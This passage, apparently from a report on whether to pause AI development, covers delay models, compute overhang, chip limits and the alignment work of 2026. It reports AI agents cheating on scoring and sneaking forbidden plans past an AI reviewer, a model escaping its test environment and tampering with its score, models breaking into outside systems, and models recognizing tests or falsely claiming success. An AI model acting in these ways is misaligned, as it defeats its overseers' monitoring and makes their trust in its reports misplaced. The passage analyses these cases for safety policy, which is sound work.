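The best reply to Bostrom is that most people also care whether humanity survives after they die. His model gives no weight to anyone born after today, including children born during the delay. He does not claim that this view is right overall, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. But even a small concern for later generations changes the answer.

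The commenter who found the misprint asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. If such a small sacrifice changes the best delay this much, a purely selfish calculation is a poor guide for a government.

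The measure also gives two very different scenarios the same value. In the first, AI has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. In the second, it is certain to kill 97 percent of people, and the rest live for 1,400 years. The same commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that most people would find the second scenario abhorrent, yet the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people deliberately may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the simple model ignores fairness.

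Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that hardly anyone would accept a large risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He adds that the paper he is criticizing does not mention consent, and argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. This is a serious objection to letting a company decide, but a moratorium would also impose a risk of death on people who had not agreed to it. People who are old or seriously ill would lose the most, and Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster.

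Other measures might also save some of those lives. Better treatments for aging, perhaps developed with narrower AI, would mean fewer people die during a wait. In Bostrom's example, if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 percent within five years, a person could wait 50 years with less risk than waiting 10 years carries today. Some commenters suggested cryonics, the preservation of a body at very low temperature in the hope that doctors will someday revive it. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up. A government that wanted a long halt could fund both, though neither would help someone dying now unless it worked soon.

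The argument from deaths is still strong against an open-ended halt. At today's rate, nearly 1.9 billion people would die in 30 years, and a supporter of the halt has to explain what researchers would achieve in the later years that they could not achieve in the first ten.

### Other catastrophes during the wait

Someone who gives full weight to future generations can still have a reason to hurry. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilization before anyone builds superintelligence, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent such a disaster. A pause would also prolong the period in which people could misuse existing AI. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) shows that if the yearly chance of extinction never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity will eventually die out, so at some point even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting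 longer.

A similar, simple model illustrates how long it could be reasonable to wait, though it is not a forecast. Suppose that building AI after *t* years carries a risk of *p*₀e^(−*kt*), and that each year of waiting carries a chance *r* of losing everything to something unrelated. If the AI risk has fallen to *p*, another year of research lowers it by about *k* × *p*. That year also reduces the chance of a good outcome by about *r* × (1 − *p*), because an unrelated disaster destroys only the futures in which the AI would have been safe. Waiting stops being worthwhile when *p* falls to *r*/(*k* + *r*), where the gain and loss are equal.

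The table starts from an AI risk of 20 percent, so launching at once would succeed 80 percent of the time.

| Research speed *k* | Yearly loss *r* | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 9 years | 0.2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 79 years | 9% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | None | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |

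The best wait is shorter when research is either very fast or very slow. When *k* is 0.5, research removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk each year, and after nine years too little is left to justify more delay. When *k* is 0.001, research removes a thousandth of the risk each year, which is less than the loss from waiting. The best wait is longest at speeds in between, where research takes decades but is still worth waiting for. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a yearly loss of 0.1 percent, the best wait is no more than about 80 years at any research speed.

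In the last row, the loss is roughly the deaths of people now alive. The 62 million deaths a year are slightly less than 1 percent of the world's population, and the share of today's people who die each year will rise as they age. The row gives a wait of 8 years, while Bostrom's basic model gives 8 months for almost the same research speed. The main reason for the difference is that he uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent. That rate produces the right average lifespan, but it is about three times the current rate, so his model overstates deaths in the first years of a delay. Correcting this would favor a pause of several years over an immediate launch, even for people who care only about those now alive.

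The best wait also depends on the starting risk. MIRI thinks that catastrophe is the most likely outcome with present methods. If the risk is 95 percent and *k* is 0.1, the best wait is about 46 years with a yearly loss of 0.1 percent, and still about 23 years with a loss of 1 percent. MIRI can therefore accept the entire argument from ordinary deaths and still want a long halt. But it cannot show the value of *k*. If *k* were only 0.01, the best wait with a yearly loss of 0.1 percent would be about 235 years, and humanity would have about a 21 percent chance of losing everything to something else while waiting.

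The best reply to the argument from other catastrophes is that *r* can change. Governments could use the wait to work on vaccines, nuclear arms control and defenses against misuse of existing AI, which is part of what Ord means by existential security. Cutting *r* to a tenth would make the longest justifiable wait in the model ten times as long. Many disasters would also leave survivors who could rebuild, so they should count for less in *r* than extinction, at least for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future. The yearly loss of 0.1 percent is only an assumption, which Binder also uses as an example. But a pause could raise *r* if it made states more hostile to each other, or left them with dangerous AI and no better defense.

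Binder also points out that a government that fears for its own survival will use a higher *r* than is right for humanity as a whole. With *k* at 0.1, a government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the AI risk fell to 9 percent. Humanity, facing a 0.1 percent yearly chance, should wait until the AI risk fell to 1 percent. A new safety technique that reduced the risk from 20 to 5 percent could then make things worse for humanity by persuading that government to launch. For the same reason, a halt requires the governments that comply with it to feel reasonably secure.

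### What happens when a pause ends

In the models above, the danger at launch depends only on how much safety research people have done. The overhang argument is that the pause itself can make the launch more dangerous. While developers are not allowed to train larger models, manufacturers may keep making better chips, and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once. Bostrom warns that capabilities might then grow explosively, without people having had a chance to learn from the weaker systems that would otherwise have come first.

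Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the supply of available chips and the efficiency of methods would each double every year. Effective compute would then grow fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five. Without a pause, developers would build several generations of models over those five years, and researchers could study each one. After a five-year pause that stopped only training, the first new model could have a thousand times the effective compute of the last model before the pause.

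That model would be no more powerful than the one developers would have built by then anyway. Alignment researchers would also have had five years to prepare for it, but they would have lost the chance to observe smaller failures in the generations between. The overhang argument is therefore strongest if researchers learn mainly from new models, and weaker if they can make much progress through theory and work on existing models.

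There is little historical evidence for expecting a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies develop, looked for technologies that stopped advancing while their inputs improved and then advanced suddenly when work resumed. It found no clear example, but few technologies have stopped in this way, so the search could not rule out such a jump. AI might also be an exception because a developer can quickly put a larger stock of chips to use, whereas a manufacturer that resumed work on an abandoned aircraft would have to rebuild factories and train staff.

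The more important reply is that governments could plan how the pause ends. If they raised the limit on effective compute fourfold at a time, with six months of testing after each step, they would release the thousandfold increase over two and a half years, and researchers would get their intermediate models. MIRI's draft partly does this, because its research ban would shrink the increase that builds up during the halt, and a monitored global project would follow. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* likewise replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms.

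A gradual exit takes political strength just when companies and rival states most want to resume. Inspectors would have to keep enforcing a limit that everyone knew was temporary, and each step would have to depend on safety results rather than on the date. A six-month pause that simply expired would not provide the political strength, enforcement or safety conditions for such an exit. A treaty that had worked for ten years might provide them, but nobody could control the exit if methods had improved so much that ordinary computers could train dangerous models. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to limit chips and research as well as training, and to agree on the exit beforehand, but a much weaker reason never to pause.

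### The worry about a permanent stop

Bostrom fears that a moratorium its supporters presented as brief might become a permanent ban, or that governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Humanity would then lose whatever superintelligence could have offered, including protection against other disasters.

He suggests two ways this could happen. First, people tend to dread an immediate danger far more than a distant one, much as someone who wants to swim hesitates to get into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, leaders might decide to wait a little longer, and the same reasons would seem just as good the next time. Second, the delays could continue even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades may suit them. By the time they are old, younger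 leaders have replaced them and want their own delay.

The danger of a pause depends heavily on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it grows out of a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced global ban is the most dangerous because development could not continue anywhere, which makes the ban effective but also hard to escape. Bostrom is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centers are idle.

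These mechanisms are plausible, but they are not evidence that a ban would last forever. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, except under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. A permanent ban would also have to survive every change of government and every crisis in which a state wanted the technology. Unlike extinction, a mistaken ban would be reversible, even after a century.

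The illustrative model shows how likely a permanent pause would have to be to outweigh the benefits of waiting. With *k* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.1 percent, waiting 30 years raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent. If *q* is the chance that the pause never ends, and a permanent stop counts as a total loss, then waiting is still better when (1 − *q*) × 0.96 is more than 0.80, which allows a *q* of up to about 17 percent. If *k* is only 0.01, the limit falls to about 5 percent, because research is so slow that waiting gains little.

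How bad a permanent stop would be depends on what people value. It would be a nearly total loss for someone who hopes to settle the galaxy or live 1,400 years. Someone who mainly wants their grandchildren to have lives like their own would lose far less, and could reasonably accept a much higher *q*.

Supporters of a halt could make it much less likely to become permanent by having it expire every ten years unless both Washington and Beijing renewed it. Under MIRI's draft, either government could prevent the halt from ending. With an expiry date, officials who wanted more time would have to show what the previous ten years of research had achieved, but one impatient government could end the halt while superintelligence was still too dangerous to build. A government that puts the risk from AI at 95 percent should prefer MIRI's rule, while one that puts it at 20 percent and expects slow research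 has good reason to insist on the expiry date.

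## How much alignment progress a year of delay would bring

The simple model of waiting described earlier depends on how quickly research reduces the risk from AI, which nobody has measured. That speed depends on what researchers have to work with, and a policy that gives them more time can take away other things they need. A commenter on MIRI's draft treaty raised this objection in an online discussion, writing that serial time is not the only input that matters. The field also needs capable AI systems, computing power, money and talented people. The commenter asked MIRI how much it valued an extra year by itself, compared with an extra year in which researchers could study capable AI systems.

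### What each kind of delay would give researchers

The table compares a halt on MIRI's terms, a pause of a few years at most, and pacing.

| Input | Halt | Pause | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial time | Decades | Months or a few years | Some extra time with each model generation |
| Skilled people | Many capability researchers would need other work, but some alignment projects would need approval | Companies can lend staff to safety work until training resumes | Most capability researchers keep their present jobs |
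| Computing power | Inspectors limit training, but chips can still run existing models | Chips that were training new models become free | Safety work competes with capability work unless a rule reserves a share |
| Capable models to study | Existing models and new small ones | Existing models | New models, arriving more slowly |
| AI labor | Stays near its level at the start | Stays near its level at the start | Keeps improving |

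Defenders of MIRI's plan replied that a halt need not leave researchers short of resources. A government safety team that needed more computing power could ask the international body for it, and if independent experts agreed, the body could build the team a data center. The defenders also expected a treaty to take at least a year, and more likely three, to come into force, by which time they thought developers would have trained models about as capable as anyone could safely use. The first reply addresses access to computing power but not to stronger models, which the halt is meant to prevent. The second assumes that no disaster happens before the treaty takes effect.

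AI labor cannot fully replace time, because some of the work has to wait for people or experiments. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people would, and the rest goes no faster than before. Research then speeds up overall by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*). If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, a year brings about 3.6 years of progress at the old pace. Doubling the AI's speed raises this only to about 4.2 years, and no further increase in speed can raise it above 5. To exceed that limit, researchers would have to hand over some of the remaining 20 percent, which probably includes the judgments that are hardest to check.

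### Alignment research before large language models

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, thought access to capable models mattered far more than time. She argued that people get complex systems right by observing a failure, changing something and checking whether the change worked. In her view, a pause would disrupt this process by limiting researchers to models that developers could already align fairly well, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. She added that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so alignment research might not flourish while governments held back capability research.

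Belrose's evidence came from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran small experiments in reinforcement learning. She considered the results poor. MIRI had since admitted that its theoretical work failed, and a research program that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016 had proved mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She thought some of the theory had even done harm by spreading misleading ideas. In another pause, she expected plausible but false speculation to become orthodoxy again, because nobody could refute it by experiment.

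The comparison is seriously flawed because the early field was tiny. Probably fewer than a hundred people worked on alignment full time for most of the 2010s. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which may be more people than the whole field had a decade earlier, though many of those employees went to work on security. A small field with little money might have achieved little even with excellent models to study.

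Early researchers also achieved more than Belrose allowed. Her first example of recent success was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings as the score. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had demonstrated it by 2017 on video games and simulated robots. A 2016 paper Amodei co-wrote described reward hacking, in which a system games its score, and ten years later his company was searching its training tasks for that problem. Still, researchers could not find out how well human feedback would work on a general assistant until they had a language model to try it on. The early record suggests that researchers can develop good ideas through theory without capable models, but cannot easily tell which of their ideas are good.

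A pause begun now would not recreate those conditions, because researchers would still have the models of 2026 to study. Each new generation weakens Belrose's historical argument by giving researchers better models to study. Her point about the feedback loop still applies to failures that first appear in models nobody has built yet.

### An experiment with automated researchers

The best evidence on AI labor comes from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could invent training methods that repair misbehavior in other models. Chen worked on the study through a fellowship program at Anthropic, where Kirchner is employed. They chose ten failures that other researchers had already learned to measure:

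| Failure | What the faulty model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it otherwise treats as false |
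| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another AI approved the code, the agent trained a small open model (about 2 to 7 billion parameters) for roughly 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with all five agents. The rules forbade copying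 answers from a stronger model or training on test questions.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closed. A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent on a test closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests but made no progress on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

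The best methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and continued to work on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also almost always improved on the original model's behavior in conversations that another AI steered to provoke misbehavior. But the agents did not eliminate the failures. In a follow-up on sycophancy, for example, two runs with the full set of tools closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

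For comparison, the team asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average), had written a paper on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An AI agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for training, compared with $150 for a human. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one human's work.

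Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison, because the agents could test an idea, see the score and improve it, while the humans had to submit theirs untested. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and more at stake, might have had better ideas than the volunteers. The result shows that AI can search through methods cheaply, which is very useful, but not that it has better judgment about research.

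The agents did no better when the team gave them a human idea to start from, which suggests that they needed little guidance on these problems. But they had already read the human literature and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on the same published approach. Humans had also already decided which failures mattered and built tests for them.

Most of this research could continue under a halt, provided officials did not classify better training methods as forbidden research. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, one chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in half an hour, roughly one five-thousandth of what the draft treaty would let a developer use without permission. The draft would also allow the existing model that the agents ran on. On this evidence, MIRI's halt would hinder researchers much less than Belrose feared, at least when they study failures that appear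 in small models.

### What faster repairs leave undone

If two days of AI work can noticeably reduce a known failure, a year is ample time to work through all the failures researchers can already measure. A year would help less with failures nobody has measured, because automated researchers would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangers may be new, or too minor in present models for anyone to have built a test.

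Slow experiments are another obstacle. Five agents running half-hour trials can train 150 models in 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, 150 trials would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will therefore fall behind capability research, which usually gets quicker feedback. Serial time is most valuable in these cases, because faster thinking does little to shorten a three-day experiment.

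They also did not check whether the repairs last. Further reinforcement learning on other tasks might undo a repair or create a new fault. In a smaller trial on a more realistic system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full training. The small gap is encouraging because the weaker model made the corrections, but both scores come from the same kind of automated test and cover only the ten failures.

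The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents wrote training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed it. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence of what a determined saboteur could do.

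### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

The interruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are the closest thing to a trial of a pause. They are weak evidence because each lasted only days or weeks, the companies changed many things at once, and most of the results come from the companies themselves.

In April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses in training, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the review process and found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments, ranging from broken tasks to loopholes that rewarded cheating. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers switched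 from model training to safeguards and security.

To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own score. The company's public models did nothing as serious in the simulations, which is fairly good evidence that repairing environments makes models safer. But the repairs were incomplete, partly because reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. It then paused its riskier environments for several more weeks.

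OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers spent the time isolating training systems from the internet and expanding the monitoring of models. Safety and alignment work had priority for moving to the more secure systems. Monitoring now uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, so the pause has permanently added to OpenAI's computing needs.

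OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the clearest improvement. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, monitors flagged the new model for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also warns in the card that models can sometimes recognize a test, which makes good results less convincing.

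The pause probably accounts for only a small part of Astra's improvement. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining, which comes before the stage that the company paused. The progress also did not carry over reliably to the next model. In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month after the large run resumed, the company halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

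OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had AI agents attack its research environments, and they found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on October 1. It reported better security from those 11 days but no gain in alignment. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. Three weeks after training resumed, they still had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

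Anthropic's latest delay postponed training by at least six weeks. The training is now due to start in January, so the delay has no results yet. In November the company moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they joined dozens who had already switched. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

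Much of the documented work in these interruptions went into containing models. That is a sensible use of a few weeks, because researchers need secure systems to study dangerous models. But a government that agreed to a year of delay to advance alignment could find that companies had spent most of it on overdue security work.

### Whether management matters more than length

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa argues that what people do with a pause matters more than how long it lasts. If a government imposed a pause late, he would prefer one year led by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, to three years led by the average head of an AI company. He expects AI to do most of the research, so the speed of progress would depend mainly on how capable a system people dared to trust and how well they understood its findings. He guesses that research could move more than ten times as fast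 under good management as under bad management, while making a pause ten times as long would take immense political effort.

Kwa gives invented figures for three successive AI systems. The table shows how long each would take, on those figures, to do 20 years' worth of research and how much risk that would involve.

| System | Research speed | Risk of catastrophe per year | Time needed | Approximate total risk |
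|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times normal | 0.2% | 2 years | 0.4% |
| Middle | 20 times normal | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| Strongest | 40 times normal | 5% | 6 months | 2.5% |

A good manager with two years would choose the weakest system, which carries about a sixth of the risk of the strongest, but one with only six months would need the strongest to finish. Kwa's figures therefore support his emphasis on choosing the right system, but they also show that the length of a pause matters, because a longer pause makes the safest choice possible. The high speeds are questionable too. By the formula given earlier, research could go 40 times as fast only if people did no more than 2.5 percent of the work, which would leave them little opportunity to understand what the AI has found.

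Some people who replied to Kwa disagreed with him about how hard alignment is. One expected everyone to die as soon as any fixed-length pause ended, however well people managed it. On that view, a three-year pause is just three times as good as a one-year pause, because people live two years longer.

Another disagreement was over whether AI becomes dangerous before it becomes very useful for research. Kwa thought the evidence mostly ruled this out, because models were improving faster at programming and mathematics than they were becoming misaligned or better at covert sabotage. A critic answered that the fact that existing models are harmless is little evidence that a model able to double the speed of the hardest alignment research would be too. Kwa said he would reconsider if models stopped improving at research judgment while their misbehavior became more frequent or more extreme. He wrote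 this before the attack on Hugging Face, which was more extreme than the familiar cheating on tests. Astra's results point the other way, so the events of 2026 did not settle the disagreement.

Even an excellent manager would have to decide which AI systems to trust with the research. Business Standard, reporting on the companies' November proposals, noted that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

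### How anyone could know that alignment is solved

The same difficulty arises when a delay is about to end. MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt include a consensus among experts that their methods would work on superintelligence, and reaching that consensus would take strong evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why this evidence is so hard to get.

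Nobody can safely release a superintelligence to see whether it causes a catastrophe. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and measurements of activity inside the network, and judge how much these reveal about a superintelligence. Such judgments have often been wrong. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. An equally confident mistake about alignment would be more dangerous, because it might lead people to release a system that they could not withdraw.

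Adding more tests helps less than it seems to. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests were independent, it would pass all ten about once in ten billion tries. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the model can recognize when it is being tested and so pass every test, its chance of passing all ten rises to about 5 percent, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change that. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers could badly overestimate a model's safety in this way even if each experiment was correct.

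They expect automated research to make the problem worse, even without deliberate sabotage. Developers train AI researchers partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same errors. Models already misreport their work. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. If each generation of AI helps judge the safety of the next, early errors can carry over to later generations. If each judgment has a 95 percent chance of being correct, ten in a row would all be correct only about 60 percent of the time.

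Blind trials of detection methods would be more convincing evidence than a long list of passed tests. One team could train models with hidden faults, as Anthropic did with its 80 faulty environments, and another team could try to pick them out from sound models. This would measure how often the detection methods fail. A year with existing models would be enough for many such trials, though planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

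Researchers could also predict how the next model will misbehave before anyone trains it. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to make such forecasts from the records of earlier generations. A series of correct predictions would be evidence that researchers understood how misalignment arises, and a model's good behavior alone cannot provide that evidence. But researchers need a new model to test each prediction. Pacing would supply such models, while a halt would limit researchers to old records and new small models. But a halt would give theorists more time to explain how a network's goals form, and interpretability researchers more time to check the explanation against what existing networks compute.

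If researchers could predict failures reliably, they could also estimate how much a year of work reduces the risk from the next model. Nobody can now make that estimate for superintelligence. Even a perfect record of predictions over several generations of models would come from systems that people could still correct. Whoever ended the delay would have to judge whether that record also applied to a system that people could not correct.

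## How long limits on chips and training could hold back capabilities

A delay gives researchers more time only as long as the limits on AI development hold. Chips are the easiest thing to limit, but algorithmic progress means that any fixed limit allows more capable AI every year.

### Why governments can control AI chips

Inspectors can count and audit hardware, as Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human*, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders instantly. Advanced chips also depend on very few suppliers. ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Each machine ships in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to a Mint article by three Berkeley professors, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. AI chips also need a lot of very fast memory, and PauseAI's *Building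 the Pause Button* lists only three main makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

China has tried hard to replace these suppliers. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. By 2024 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing fairly advanced chips on older machines, although PauseAI reports that many of the chips were faulty.

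Large clusters are also easy to spot. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes. Sixteen draw up to 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for controlling the chip factories, because a factory is much harder to hide than a data center. But closing the factories would not remove the chips people already own, so the length of a pause depends partly on what someone could do with a small cluster.

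### How better methods wear away a fixed limit

Suppose that training an AI with some dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods and that, as in MIRI's draft treaty, anyone may own 16 H100 chips without declaring them. At 40 percent of its top speed, one chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A cluster of 16 would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so it would need about 2,500 years to train the dangerous model.

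If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by *r* every year, the cluster could do the training in a single year after

*t* = ln(2,500) / ln(*r*)

years of progress. The table also shows the result for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would need 40 years today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 16 chips suffice | Years until 1,000 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 3.4 |
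| 6-fold | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 16-fold | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The training itself would take another year. With the higher chip efficiency that MIRI assumes, the times for 16 chips would be two to ten months shorter.

These figures are pessimistic because they assume that the cluster's owner knows the best methods, that methods improve as quickly during a pause as before it, and that they work as well on 16 chips as on 100,000. They also leave out the limit that memory places on model size, since 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes in total.

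Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Cutting it from 16 chips to one would gain about two and a half years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, but only eight months if it fell 60-fold. After that, they would have to restrict ordinary computers.

### How quickly methods have improved

The 3-fold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

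*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no amount of scale would remove. The other two terms are the errors caused by the finite size of the model and its data. Ho and colleagues let the effective size of both grow exponentially over time, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger and trained on more data. The growth rate that best fits real models measures how quickly methods have improved.

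*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. In the example, the limit of 16 chips would therefore last from 4 to 13 years.

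These data end before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily to make models reason step by step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6-fold a year for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, possibly 10-fold or more. It warns that the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result nearly 10-fold.

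The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes improvements in the training that follows pretraining. In an online discussion, one critic called it too high, arguing that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and that test questions leak into training data. The critic added that newer models also use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

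MIRI's figure also measures how quickly followers reproduce what a leading developer has already done. Followers know that it is possible, and they can often train their models on the leader's outputs. If governments stopped development before anyone had built the dangerous system, a developer who cheated would have no such example to copy. Rates between 3-fold and 10-fold are therefore a better guide for a halt at the present frontier, while MIRI's range matters more if a dangerous model already exists. At 10-fold, the limit of 16 chips would last 3.4 years.

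Gundlach and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress from the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. They attribute a 3.2-fold yearly fall to better algorithms, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and about a 1.3-fold yearly fall to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the algorithmic figure closely matches Epoch AI's older estimate for training and Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold. The match is weaker support than it looks, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

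### Whether a pause would slow the improvement

Researchers discover better methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most clever past innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers would have skipped the trial and error behind them or spent their time on small adjustments with no lasting value. But the commenter agreed that hardware restrictions would eventually fail.

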